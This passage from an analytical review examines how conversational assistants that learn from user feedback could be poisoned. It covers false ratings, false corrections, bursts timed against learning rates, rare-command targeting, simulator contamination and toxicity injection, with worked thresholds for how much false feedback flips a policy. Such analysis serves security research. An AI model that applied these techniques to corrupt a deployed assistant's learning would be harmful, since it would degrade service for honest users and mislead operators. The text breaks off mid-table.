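People at home seldom rate their assistant, but they repeat themselves, interrupt it and give up. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias et al., 2019) describes how a query rewriter in Amazon's Alexa learned from such behaviour. The rewriter sits between speech recognition and language understanding, and replaces a request that usually fails with one that usually works. For instance, it turned "play maj and dragons" into "play imagine dragons".

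The system divided three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers into sessions, in which successive requests were no more than 45 seconds apart. A session counted as a failure if it ended with an interruption such as "stop", or if the customer gave up after Alexa failed to handle the request. Every other session counted as a success. Interruptions are implicit feedback in the sense used here, because the system has to interpret them as a rating, although the paper calls them explicit.

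The rewriter then used the logs to estimate how often one request led to another and how often each ended well. For an original request *s* and a possible replacement *t*, it calculated:

score(t) = P(success | t) × Σ P⁽ⁿ⁾(t | s)

P(success | t) is the probability that a session ends successfully right after *t*, and P⁽ⁿ⁾(t | s) is the probability that a customer who says *s* will say *t* exactly *n* requests later. The sum runs over all values of *n*. Suppose the recogniser often produces "turn off the eating", which never works. If 60 per cent of the affected customers then say "turn off the heating", and that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the replacement scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The original scores zero, so the system starts replacing it for everybody.

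Human annotators checked 5,679 rewrites and put their accuracy at 93.4 per cent. In a live comparison of over two weeks, the rewriter cut the rate of defective responses by more than 30 per cent. Three months after launch, helpful rewrites outnumbered harmful ones by nearly 12 to 1.

The harmful replacements show how honest behaviour can mislead the system. For example, it learned to replace a request for Lil Wayne's "Carter Five" with "Carter Four". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that in such cases the first request had often failed for a time, so people asked for something similar instead, and the system mistook their change of mind for a correction. The definition of success is also so broad that a customer who hears the wrong answer and leaves without saying anything may count as satisfied.

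This is close to Bispham's suggestion that attackers could make inappropriate corrections. An attacker would say "turn off the heating", follow it with "turn up the heating", and accept the result. Under the scoring rule, the effect depends heavily on how well the first phrase already works. If both commands succeed 95 per cent of the time and honest users rarely say one after the other, attackers would have to produce more than half of all sessions containing "turn off the heating" for the false replacement to win. If a phrase always fails by itself and only one honest user in five goes on to correct it, attackers could outscore the honest correction with just over a sixth of the sessions containing that phrase. Everyday commands therefore look well protected, but rare or often misheard phrases look much less so.

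Corrupting the real rewriter would be at least as hard as these shares suggest, because it ignored phrases used by too few customers and dropped rewrites that caused more trouble than the original request. But *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), also by Alexa researchers, points out that once a rewrite is in use, feedback on it can be misleading, because customers react to the rewritten request rather than the one they made. Over time, training that ignores this difference leads to both unnecessary rewrites and missed ones. A false correction that got through could therefore distort some of the evidence that would otherwise help to remove it.

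### Reward estimators

Su and colleagues built a reward estimator for a telephone system that covered about 150 Cambridge restaurants. It described each turn with 74 numbers, including ones for the user's most likely intention, the system's reply and the length of the dialogue so far. A neural network trained on 8,565 earlier dialogues condensed each conversation into 64 numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts outcomes for new cases from their similarity to known ones, then estimated the probability of success.

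If the probability was above 0.85, the policy received the 20 points for success, and if it was below 0.15, it received none. Between those values, the system asked the caller, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" The answer set the reward for that dialogue and became a new example for the estimator. During the first 50 dialogues, the uncertain range was wider, so the system asked more often.

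The researchers compared this method with three others, using paid participants from Mechanical Turk. They trained three policies with each method, on 500 dialogues apiece, and averaged the results.

| Source of the reward | Dialogues rated successful, from the 400th to the 500th |
|---|---|
| Rating, used only if the completion check agreed | 85.0% |
| Estimator trained on 1,000 simulated dialogues | 89.0% |
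| Rating after every dialogue | 90.7% |
| Estimator that asked when uncertain | 91.7% |

The differences between the last three are too small to be meaningful. When Su and colleagues continued two of the methods to 850 dialogues, the estimator that asked for ratings when uncertain averaged 90.9 per cent success over the extra dialogues, compared with 87.1 per cent for constant ratings, a statistically significant difference. They attribute it to the estimator's built-in allowance for inaccurate ratings. All these success rates are based on users' ratings, so they share the weakness that the 2011 experiment exposed.

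The estimator's own mistakes were mostly failed dialogues that it classified as successes. Across the three training runs, it requested 454 ratings from users and classified the other 2,096 dialogues itself. It was right about practically every dialogue that users considered successful, but only 52 per cent of the 204 that they considered failures. It therefore rewarded about 98 dialogues that had left the user dissatisfied. The policy was improving throughout, so the estimator had few failures to learn from.

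Asking less often also gives each answer more influence. When every user gives a rating, a false one corrupts the reward for a single dialogue. Here 454 answers determined the rewards for 2,550 dialogues, or between five and six each. How far an answer's influence reaches depends on a similarity function:

k(d, d′) = p² exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²)

Here *d* and *d′* are the 64-number summaries of two dialogues, ‖d − d′‖ is the distance between them, *p*² sets the maximum similarity, and *l* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two dialogues a distance *l* apart have 61 per cent of the maximum similarity, and two dialogues 3*l* apart have about 1 per cent. A false answer therefore mostly affects dialogues that resemble the attacker's own.

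The system asks its question where it has the least evidence, so there may be few honest answers about similar dialogues to outweigh a false one. If several false answers pushed the estimate above 0.85, the system would also stop asking about such dialogues, and honest users couldn't correct it. Attackers can't count on being asked, although an unusual conversation should improve their chances. The allowance for inaccurate ratings gives each answer less weight, but it assumes that errors are random. If a group of people gave the same false answer, it would look more like good evidence than noise. Su and colleagues tested their estimator on careless raters but not on coordinated ones.

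An attacker could also try to mislead the estimator without giving a rating. Dialogue length was one of the most prominent features in the summaries, and long failed dialogues resembled one another. Someone who dragged out a conversation after getting a correct answer might therefore make the dialogue look like a failure.

### Learning in commercial assistants

When Bispham called mistraining hypothetical, commercial assistants may still have had hand-written dialogue policies, but Alexa was already learning from its customers' reactions through its query rewriter. The rewriter had been in production for more than nine months when Ponnusamy and colleagues reported on it in 2019, and it updated itself daily. In Bispham's scheme it belongs at the Orient stage, since it changes how the assistant interprets what the user said.

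Skill routing is closer to deciding what to do. A skill is one of the assistant's functions or applications, such as shopping, weather or music. The router chooses which interpretation of a request to accept and which skill should handle it. *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, by Kachuee, Nam and colleagues at Amazon's Alexa AI group (2022), describes a router trained as a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which every choice earns its reward immediately, with no later turns to plan for.

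The reward was a measure of user satisfaction that combined explicit feedback, implicit feedback and the output of machine-learning models. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems* (2022), which builds on this work, describes the reward as based on customer-satisfaction metrics from a model. The router therefore learned at least partly from a reward estimator. An attacker would have to behave in ways that the estimator associates with dissatisfaction, and the paper on the router does not list those behaviours.

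The new router learned from logs of an earlier one, using an objective that averages the following quantity over all the logged choices:

r × π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

Here *r* is the logged reward, *a* is the chosen combination of interpretation and skill, *x* is the information about the request, and each π is the probability that the new or old router makes that choice. The division corrects for how often the old router made each choice. If it picked a certain skill for a request only 2 per cent of the time, each reward logged for that choice gets a weight of 50 when training evaluates a router that always picks it. When the logs contain only a few examples of a rare choice, a few false rewards could determine its estimated value. Engineers usually cap these weights, which would limit the effect.

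Kachuee and colleagues tested the method on about 6 million customers of a commercial assistant, which they do not name but which is most likely Alexa, given their employer. They trained four routers in succession, one a week, and limited how far each could depart from existing behaviour. The average reward was generally higher than with the previous routing method. For example, the learned router correctly sent "get some cheeto puffs" to shopping instead of general knowledge, but wrongly treated "what is the best song in the world" as a request to find music. The fourth router did slightly worse than the third, as an evaluation on logged data had predicted, but it went live because the drop was within the permitted range. In the proposed system, new routers go live automatically unless they fail preset checks, in which case a human expert investigates.

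By 2022, Amazon researchers had trained a decision-making component on real customers' reactions. Their paper documents live tests but does not establish how long the router stayed in use afterwards. Unlike the dialogue policies in the Cambridge experiments, the router did not plan several turns ahead.

### Company statements in 2025 and 2026

Apple keeps less audio than its competitors. Apple (2025) said it retains recordings of Siri conversations only if users opt in. By default, however, it stores the category of each request and whether Siri completed it, according to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026. It may use such data for up to two years to improve its products, including by fine-tuning Siri. Users who opt in also contribute transcripts and Siri's responses, and Apple may have human graders judge how effective a response was, according to its *Improve Siri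 and Dictation & Privacy*. A completion record or a grade could easily serve as a reward, but Apple does not say it uses either that way.

Google is more direct about training on what people say at home. *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity* says that when a setting called Home History is on, Google uses activity such as voice queries to improve its services, "including training generative AI models". The page does not specify whether this includes audio recordings. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reported in July that a Gemini privacy notice now excludes voice recordings from generative training except to address abuse or harm. If that exclusion also covers Gemini for Home, Google would be training on transcripts and other records of the conversations. *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve* describes how Google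 also trains the software that detects "Hey Google", which controls only when the assistant wakes up. Google uses federated learning for this, in which devices train on their own data and send back changes to the model instead of the data itself.

Amazon's position is harder to establish. *Alexa, Echo Devices and Your Privacy* confirms that Amazon uses customers' requests to train speech recognition and language understanding. In an undated interview, Amazon also mentioned "on-the-fly self-learning" that improves Alexa without retraining its models. This would fit the query rewriter, which stores its replacements in a database, but Amazon does not make that connection in the interview.

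There is less evidence about the newer Alexa+, which runs on language models. A commentary from Washington University in St. Louis says that Amazon wants to train Alexa+ on customers' commands, but this is an outsider's account. Gizmodo's *Amazon Will Listen to All Your Voice Recordings If You Use Alexa* reports that Amazon acknowledged in 2023 using voice recordings to help train its AI, and later did not clarify whether it still did. Amazon's *Generative AI Development Disclosure*, which covers its voice assistants along with other services, lists preference ranking as one way Amazon may prepare training data and user feedback as one way it evaluates its services. The disclosure does not state whether the rankings come from customers, or whether an interruption or a repeated command affects Alexa+'s training.

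## How much false reward it takes to change a policy

A handful of false complaints among thousands of honest ratings usually won't change an assistant's policy. The number needed depends mainly on the value gap and the poisoned share. The value gap is the difference in expected reward between the best action and the one the attacker prefers. The poisoned share is the fraction of the feedback on a given situation that comes from the attacker. For an assistant that averages its ratings, a short calculation relates the two. Theoretical work covers tasks with several steps, but mostly under assumptions that fit an insider better than an ordinary caller.

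### A worked example

Suppose an assistant can either carry out the command "turn off the heating" or decline it. Each response gets a rating between −1 and +1, and the assistant chooses the response with the higher average. Declining is sometimes right because the assistant has misheard. Honest ratings average 0.8 for carrying out the command and 0.1 for declining, a value gap of 0.7.

A group of attackers wants the assistant to decline. They supply a share *p* of the ratings on each response, always giving −1 when it carries out the command and +1 when it declines. The averages become:

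carry out: 0.8(1 − p) − p

decline: 0.1(1 − p) + p

Declining has the higher average once 2p exceeds 0.7(1 − p), which happens when p is above 0.7/2.7, or about 26 per cent. That is 350 false ratings for every 1,000 honest ones. Attackers don't have to arrange to rate the same share of each kind of response. If everyone rates every response they receive, and attackers make 26 per cent of the requests, they will rate about 26 per cent of each kind.

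For any value gap *g* and a rating scale of width *W* (here 2), the preference flips when

p > g / (g + W)

Attackers therefore need g/W false ratings for each honest one, and half the value gap takes half as many.

A trained policy may decline so rarely that attackers have little chance to praise it for declining. If they can only punish the correct response, they have to lower its average below 0.1, because they cannot raise the average for declining. False ratings must then make up 0.7/1.8, or about 39 per cent, of the ratings for the correct response, which is 636 for every 1,000 honest ones. The table keeps the honest average for carrying out the command at 0.8 and varies the average for declining.

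| Value gap | Share needed if attackers punish and praise | Share needed if they only punish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 13% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 26% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 43% | 83% |

Attackers who can only praise the wrong response need a much larger share, 78 per cent in the original case. But that is a share only of the ratings given to refusals, which may be few. If honest users have rated only 20 refusals, just over 70 false ratings would be enough.

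Altschuler, Brunel and Malek discuss the general limit in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (2018). When rewards lie within a fixed range, contaminating a share of them can move their average by at most that share times the range. Collecting more data doesn't lower this limit if the share stays the same. Altschuler and colleagues therefore subtract the unavoidable uncertainty about each option from the gap between the options. If nothing remains, a learner can't tell which option is better even with unlimited data. The learner they propose compares medians instead of averages. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) describes other learners that find the best option despite some corrupted rewards.

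### Rare commands and close decisions

The 26 per cent in the example is a share of the ratings on one command, not of all the feedback the operator receives. If honest users rate "turn off the heating" 10,000 times, attackers need 3,500 false ratings. If honest users rate "close the greenhouse vents" 20 times, eight are enough, and one household could supply them. A policy that learns from summary features may pool the greenhouse command with similar ones. Honest feedback on those commands would then dilute the false ratings, but the false ratings would also affect them.

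It is also a share of ratings, not of people. If one honest user in 100 leaves a rating and every attacker does, 350 attackers among 100,000 honest users can produce 350 false ratings per 1,000 honest ones. Implicit feedback removes much of the attackers' advantage, because people provide it just by using the assistant.

False feedback changes close decisions first, and the standard task reward makes some choices between acting and asking for confirmation close. In the earlier calculation, asking was worth 17.8 points. When the assistant is 90 per cent sure of a command, acting at once is worth 17, only 0.8 points less. Suppose attackers report failure whenever the assistant asks and success whenever it acts, and each report grants or withholds the 20 points for success. The assistant would stop asking at 90 per cent certainty once attackers supplied about 4 per cent of the reports. At 55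 per cent certainty, where the gap is 7.8 points, they would need to supply about 27 per cent. Attackers would therefore find it easiest to make the assistant skip confirmation when it is fairly sure, which would lead it to act on more misheard commands.

Honest users' mistakes also narrow the value gap. In the Cambridge telephone trial, mistaken ratings cut the difference in reward between success and failure from 20 points to 7.4. If one action always completes the task and another never does, attackers would have to supply half the ratings to close the gap when honest users make no mistakes, but only 27 per cent with the errors found in the trial.

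### Bursts of false feedback

If the dialogue manager values each action by a plain average of its ratings, false ratings have to offset the whole history. A fixed learning rate gives recent ratings more weight, so a short burst of false ones can be enough to change the policy. With a learning rate of 0.1, five ratings of −1 in a row lower the estimate for carrying out the command from 0.8 to 0.06, below the 0.1 for declining. With a rate of 0.01, the same change takes 50 such ratings, and with an average built on 1,000 honest ratings it takes 637.

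Honest users can reverse the change only if the assistant still carries out the command occasionally. Suppose it declines except in one request out of 20, when it chooses at random between declining and carrying out the command. It then carries out the command about once in 40 requests. After a burst of five false ratings, a single typical honest rating would restore the old preference, but users might have to wait 40 requests to give it. If the policy changes only overnight, attackers might fit in 20 false ratings before the assistant starts declining. Recovery would then take eight honest ratings, or about 320 requests. Attackers are limited too, because they can't punish a response while the assistant isn't giving it.

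Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, use this loss of evidence to attack bandits, the kind of learner used for skill routing. Their attacker cannot alter honest ratings and can only add false ones within the normal scale, like someone who registers fake accounts on a restaurant-recommendation site. Of the models discussed here, theirs is therefore the closest to an outsider who gives an assistant false feedback.

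One learner they analyse is called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". It picks the action with the highest value of

average rating + 3σ√(log t / N)

Here *N* is the number of times the learner has tried the action, *t* is the number of rounds so far, and σ describes how much the ratings vary. The second term is a bonus for actions the learner has rarely tried. False bad ratings lower the average, and because the trials that receive them still count toward *N*, the bonus shrinks too. Once *N* is large enough and the average low enough, the learner will, with high probability, never try the action again during the run.

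The attack waits until the learner has tried the correct action a certain number of times, which grows only with the logarithm of the length of the run. It then adds a batch of the lowest possible ratings, whose size is

n = N × (m − ℓ) / (ℓ − r_min)

where *m* is the correct action's average, *ℓ* is a cautious, low estimate of the value of the action the attacker prefers, and r_min is the lowest rating. With 0.8, 0.1 and −1 from the heating example, the formula gives 0.636 false ratings per honest one, the same as for attackers who can only punish. The real number would be somewhat higher, because the cautious estimate would be below 0.1.

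The attackers need to reach this share only once. After that, the learner gathers hardly any honest ratings on the correct action, so over the run, the false ratings shrink towards zero as a fraction of all feedback. Zeng and colleagues prove similar results for attackers who can add only small batches at intervals, and for ε-greedy learners, which never stop exploring. A 39 per cent share may offer little protection to a new command, for which it could amount to only a few dozen ratings in the first week.

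Some of the attack's assumptions favor the attacker. The attacker uses the learner's counts and averages, which a caller can't see, to decide when to submit the batch. The attacker can also submit false ratings for any action, even one the system didn't take, whereas a caller can react only to the response they received. Finally, the lowest possible rating has to be well below the honest average for the attacker's preferred action. Otherwise, even many bad ratings can't push the correct action's average safely below that of the preferred action.

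### Editing a stored collection

The calculations so far treat each response separately. In a conversation, Q-learning also passes value back from later turns to earlier ones, so a false reward at one turn can change the policy's choice several turns earlier. The first theoretical work on this case studied attackers with the most control.

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* considers an insider who knows how the learner will process stored rewards and can change any of them to any number. One of the two learners in the paper averages the rewards recorded for each state and action, estimates how each action changes the state, and computes the best policy from the results. The paper proves that an attacker can make this learner adopt any target policy. The proof assigns the attacker's preferred action a slightly higher value than the other actions in every state,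 then derives the rewards that would produce those values.

The necessary changes can be small. If the attacker wants to keep the largest change to any single reward as low as possible, it lies between

½(1 − γ)g and ½(1 + γ)g

where γ is the discount factor and *g* is the largest value gap in any state, plus a small safety margin. In the heating example there are no later turns, so γ has no role and both limits equal half the value gap. An insider could flip the preference by lowering every rating for carrying out the command by just over 0.35 and raising every rating for declining by the same amount. Outsiders, by contrast, have to use extreme ratings because they can't touch the honest ones.

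In one of the paper's experiments, a simulated vehicle learned to steer from 400 recorded steps, and the attack redirected it close to a destination the attacker chose. The changes to the rewards had an overall size of 0.73 (the square root of the sum of their squares), compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. In a small maze the figures were 2.64 and 21.61, so the attack had to change the rewards proportionally more. The vehicle's learner could produce only certain simple policies, so the attacker had to choose one of these as the target. The result that an attacker can impose any policy applies to the learner with a separate entry for every state and action.

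### Fixed and adaptive attacks on a live learner

An attacker who interferes while the system is learning has to act before seeing what will happen next. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* considers a Q-learner and an attacker who can raise or lower each reward by up to Δ. The paper's motivating example is a chatbot that compliments a malicious user and takes the user's feigned anger as a low reward, but its experiments use simple simulated tasks such as moving along a line or through a grid.

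The paper proves that the learner is eventually safe, meaning that it settles on the correct policy, if Δ is less than ½(1 − γ) times the smallest value gap between the best and second-best actions in any state. The reasoning is short. If the attacker changes every reward by Δ, the total effect on the value of an action is at most

Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ / (1 − γ)

The attacker can lower one action's value by this amount and raise another's by the same amount. If the gap between the two values is more than twice this amount, the attacker cannot change their order.

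Conversely, the attacker can impose a target policy if Δ is greater than ½(1 + γ) times the largest value gap they have to overcome. This factor and the one in the safety condition are the same as in the stored-data result. With γ at 0.99, as in the PyDial benchmark, the proof of safety covers changes of up to 0.5 per cent of the relevant value gap, while the proof of success requires about 99.5 per cent. Neither proof applies in the wide range between them. The safe range for dialogue is probably larger than the formula implies, because the formula allows for conversations that never end. Over the benchmark's maximum of 25 turns, the total effect would be about 22Δ instead of 100Δ.

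The paper gives both thresholds for a learner moving along a line of five positions towards a goal. The learner was provably safe if the limit on false reward was below 0.0069, and an attack was provably possible above 0.132. In practice, attacks also succeeded at 0.1, so an operator shouldn't assume a limit is safe just because it is below 0.132.

A fixed, or non-adaptive, attack applies the same rule throughout, such as complaining whenever the assistant switches off the heating. An adaptive attack tracks the learner's value estimates and gives just enough false reward to change the preference in one situation before moving on to the next. The fixed attack has to wait for random exploration to take the learner through all the relevant situations, so the time it needs can grow exponentially. The adaptive attack uses false rewards to lead the learner to those situations. The proof that it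 works quickly assumes a high limit on the false rewards and only a few target situations.

In the five-position task, the hand-designed adaptive attack left the learner off the target policy for an average of about 30 steps out of 100,000, compared with 13 for a refined version and about 9,430 for a fixed attack. The adaptive attacks had an advantage because they could change each reward by up to 1, while the fixed attack had a limit of 0.2. When both kinds had a limit of 0.1, the adaptive attacks did no better than the fixed ones.

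These experiments also used a learning rate of 0.9, so each new result made up nine-tenths of the updated estimate. The safety proof assumes that the learning rate shrinks over time. In the heating example, a single rating of 0 would make the assistant prefer to decline at a learning rate of 0.9, but at 0.1 that rating would have to be below −6.2, which the scale does not allow. The small step counts therefore apply to a learner that changes its estimates unusually far after each result.

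Unlike the paper's attacker, a caller can raise the subject of heating at any time and doesn't have to wait for exploration to reach that situation. The exponential delay therefore probably overstates the difficulty of attacking a single command.

### Rewards with a floor and a ceiling

Even if each change to a reward is limited in size, a false reward can still fall below any value an honest user could give. Most rating systems have a lowest score, which can protect a policy. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove this with a small example. A learner makes two moves, and on each it can stay in its current situation, A or B, or switch to the other. Staying earns 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B, and switching earns 1 from either. Every reward must be between 0 and 1. The attacker wants the learner always to stay,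 but can falsify the reward only when it switches.

A learner that starts in A and stays twice earns 0.5. The attacker can reduce the reward for switching to 0, but a learner that switches to B and then stays there still earns 0.6. The attack fails because switching leads to a state where staying, the action the attacker wants, earns more. If rewards could go below 0, a false reward of −0.2 for switching would cut that total to 0.4, and the attack would work. Rangi and colleagues show that when rewards have no limits, an attacker can force a learner into any target policy without knowing the task beforehand. The total false reward grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average per episode falls.

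A confirming question resembles the switch to B. False complaints can make the question look worthless, but the correct action that follows keeps its value unless the attackers falsify that action's reward too.

The example depends on the rule that the attacker leaves the preferred action's rewards alone. Rangi and colleagues impose it because a successful attack makes that action common, so changing its reward every time would take more and more false feedback as the run continued. An attacker willing to supply that feedback could raise the reward for staying in A above 0.3 and succeed. Automated speakers might be able to supply enough for a rarely used command, but for one that millions of people use every day, the amount needed would rise with the number of uses.

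Rangi and colleagues also show that an attacker can get around the floor by changing the learner's actions as well as its rewards. Changing the actions would require access to the assistant's software or to its connection with the devices it controls.

### When situations share features

When a table stores a separate value for every situation, an attacker can change one entry without affecting the others. But practical dialogue policies usually describe situations by features that many situations share. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) study linear decision processes, in which the reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features and the probabilities of what happens next also depend linearly on those features.

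They give a test for whether an attack can succeed with a total amount of false reward that grows more slowly than the length of the run. The test searches for a new set of weights that stays within a size limit and leaves the rewards for the attacker's preferred actions unchanged, while making those actions better than every alternative by the widest possible margin in the situations the learner would encounter under the target policy. If the widest margin is above zero, such an attack exists. If it is zero or negative, there are standard learners, with no special defences, that no such attack can force into the target policy.

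A hypothetical thermostat shows how shared features can protect a system. It can lower the temperature by one, two or three degrees, and it predicts the reward for each choice as a fixed amount plus a number of points per degree. An attacker wants it to choose two degrees. The predicted rewards lie on a straight line, so the highest is always at one end unless the line is flat, and no set of weights can make the prediction for two degrees higher than both of the others. If the thermostat stored a separate value for each choice, the attacker could raise the value for two degrees alone.

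The test also reproduces the earlier threshold for successful attacks from *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* when every situation has its own feature. For the two-situation example of Rangi and colleagues, it gives a margin of −0.1, which is 0.5 for staying twice minus 0.6 for switching first.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a two-legged robot run and balancing a pendulum. These tasks are not linear, so the researchers first trained a neural network to find features that made them approximately linear. They collected 100 versions of each task that the test classified as vulnerable and 100 that it classified as robust. Depending on the task, the attack succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of cases in the vulnerable versions and failed in 88 to 93 per cent in the robust ones.

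The same task could fall into either class, depending on which features the network learned. An operator therefore can't judge a dialogue task safe without examining how the system represents it. The researchers acknowledge that their proof applies only to the linear approximation. Nobody appears to have applied the test to a dialogue policy, whose features would include uncertain interpretations of speech.

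### From the theorems to a caller

Apart from Zeng and colleagues' fake accounts, all these attackers change rewards directly. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who can influence a learner only by how they behave towards it. In their simplest example, the learner earns 1 for matching the attacker's choice between two options, 0 for a mismatch, and a fixed reward *r* for doing nothing. The attacker wants it to do nothing. Their best strategy is to choose at random, so that the learner's guesses are right half the time. The attack therefore works only if *r* is greater than 0.5, whereas an attacker who could edit rewards would raise *r*.

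This is a good model of the inconsistent input that Bispham suggested. Suppose attackers say "turn it down" and mean the heating half the time and the music the other half. They could teach the assistant to ask which one they mean if asking is worth more than half as much as a correct guess. But the learner in the example deals only with the attacker. If honest users always mean the heating, attackers do best by always meaning the music. When asking is worth 0.8 times as much as a correct guess, attackers have to make up more than 20 per cent of the people using the phrase. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that, in more complicated tasks, even deciding whether an attack of this kind is possible is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

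The settings differ greatly in what they let the attacker see and change.

| Source | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* | The whole data set and the learning method | Any stored reward, by any amount |
| *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* | The task, the learning method and, at each step, the state and the value estimates | Every live reward, up to a limit |
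| Rangi and colleagues | Each state, action and reward as it occurs | Rewards for actions the attacker does not want |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | The features, and either the true rewards or estimates of them | Every live reward |
| Zeng and colleagues | The learner's averages and counts | Nothing already recorded, but can add false ratings |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | The task and how the learner will adapt | Only their own behaviour |

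An insider at a company that trains dialogue policies could come close to matching the attacker in the first row. A caller knows much less than most of these attackers, and three features of spoken dialogue weaken the results further.

The theorems about rewards assume that the attacker knows the learner's state. A spoken assistant acts on a belief state, but callers can't see its probabilities and hear only whether the assistant acted or asked for confirmation. Background noise may cause the same words to produce different beliefs, so false ratings intended for one situation end up spread over several. In the confirmation example, attackers needed about 38 false reports per 1,000 honest ones at a belief of 90 per cent. If only a quarter of their conversations produced a belief near that level, they would need about 150 conversations. Clear synthetic speech would make the belief more predictable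 but also higher, and the close decisions arise when the assistant is slightly unsure.

Most of the theorems also assume that the attacker can alter any reward. When many households share a policy, a caller can only add feedback to what honest users supply, so the formula for the poisoned share indicates the difficulty better than the limit Δ does. The attack may still take little effort with an automated speaker. At one conversation a minute for 12 hours a day, a single device could hold about 5,000 conversations a week, more than the 3,500 needed to outweigh 10,000 honest ratings. If the operator counted only one rating per account, the attackers would need 3,500 accounts.

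A caller's complaint affects the policy only after a reward estimator has interpreted it. If the estimator recognised only half of the false signals in the heating example as the attackers intend, and scored the attackers' other conversations as if they were honest, the attackers' share of conversations would have to double, from 26 to 52 per cent. They might not know which half had worked, so they would struggle to adapt. But an estimator like Su and colleagues', which applies each answer to similar conversations, can also amplify false feedback. Honest users' dialogues could then produce false rewards, and the poisoned share of the rewards could exceed the attackers' share of the conversations.

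## Poisoned dialogue records, simulated users and hidden triggers

A stored conversation records the reward, what the assistant heard, what it did and how the user reacted. An operator may train several parts of the assistant on these records. False conversations can therefore corrupt the software that interprets speech, or the simulated users with which a policy is trained, even if they barely change the estimated value of any action.

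### From a false conversation to a trained policy

Suppose an attacker says "turn off the heating". The assistant switches it off, and the attacker objects, "No, I said up." The assistant turns the heating up, and the attacker thanks it. The log now contains the audio, the transcript, the belief state at each turn, the assistant's two actions and the attacker's two reactions.

If the operator trains a policy on the log by Q-learning, this conversation yields two examples, one for each action, and neither does much harm. Under the standard task reward, switching the heating off earned −1 and led to a turn worth 19, so its value is −1 + 0.99 × 19 = 17.8, compared with 19 for an immediate success. In the other example, the assistant turned the heating up after the user asked for that, which is correct. An attacker who wants to lower the learned value of the first action would do better to abandon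 the conversation right after it, so that the conversation counts as a failure worth −1.

The false correction could do more damage elsewhere. If the operator retrains the speech recogniser on customers' corrections, the training data will include a recording of the word "off" labelled "up". If the operator fits a user simulator to the log, the same conversation will serve as an example of a user who said "off" but wanted the heating turned up.

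Storing conversations also prolongs the effect of false feedback. In a live learner with a fixed learning rate of 0.1, a false rating keeps only 12 per cent of its original influence after 20 more ratings of the same action. A stored conversation influences the system each time the operator retrains on the collection, until someone deletes it or it becomes too old to include. Until then, its influence shrinks only as honest conversations are added.

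### Simulated users fitted to false conversations

An operator can set a simulator's habits by hand or estimate them from recorded conversations. The estimated habits should be more realistic, but they also include the attackers' behaviour. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues mention an untrusted simulator as a practical setting for reward poisoning and backdoors. Their experiments did not involve dialogue, so the effect of false conversations on a dialogue simulator has to be inferred here.

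Suppose the log contains 1,000 honest conversations that begin with "turn off the heating" and 64 false ones in which the user then says "No, I said up." If the simulator learns from this log what people mean, about 6 per cent of the simulated users who say "off" will want "up". If the operator generates 100,000 dialogues with that opening, about 6,000 will contain the error. The proportion of false dialogues has not risen, but 64 conversations now look like the behaviour of thousands of different users. The operator also can't trace a simulated dialogue back to the accounts that caused the error.

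These dialogues would also produce the wrong reward. The simulator checks success against the simulated user's goal, which is false, so it counts turning the heating up as a success.

The assistant would probably become overcautious. In the earlier calculation, asking for confirmation was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was below 94 per cent. Once more than 6 per cent of simulated users say "off" and mean "up", the policy gets a higher reward by asking every time, even if speech recognition is perfect. By the same calculation, attackers would need to raise that share above 94 per cent to make the assistant turn the heating up without asking.

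Some false user habits would affect more than one command. Attackers might abandon every conversation about heating in which the assistant asks a confirming question. If the simulator uses one setting for how often users give up when questioned, these false conversations would make simulated users less patient about lights and music too. Honest conversations about those devices would dilute the effect, but whatever remained would influence every simulated dialogue.

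Testing the policy on the same simulator would not reveal the problem, because the policy has learned what that simulator rewards. Young and colleagues recommend checking the policy on a second simulator, but this would help only if the operator fitted that simulator to different conversations.

### Chatbots that learn from their users' replies

The closest experiment on systems that keep learning after release concerns open-domain chatbots, which converse without a task to complete. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) studied chatbots that an operator periodically retrains on recent conversations, as Microsoft reportedly did with Tay. Each training example consists of up to three turns of conversation and the reply that followed. The operator uses only replies written by users, because training a chatbot on its own replies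 would reinforce its mistakes. A malicious user's replies therefore become examples of what the chatbot should say.

Weeks and colleagues attacked two chatbots. They built one, DD-BART, by training a language model with 140 million parameters on about 13,000 everyday dialogues. The other was a compact version of BlenderBot, which Facebook had trained on conversations selected for qualities such as empathy and knowledge. For each chatbot, the researchers generated 24,000 ten-turn conversations in which other chatbots played the honest users and automated agents played the attacker.

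In every conversation selected for attack, the malicious agent was abusive each time it spoke. The table shows the percentage of replies that were toxic after retraining, for attacks in which another chatbot, trained to be abusive, wrote the attacker's lines.

| Conversations attacked | DD-BART, ordinary input | DD-BART, toxic input | BlenderBot, ordinary input | BlenderBot, toxic input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
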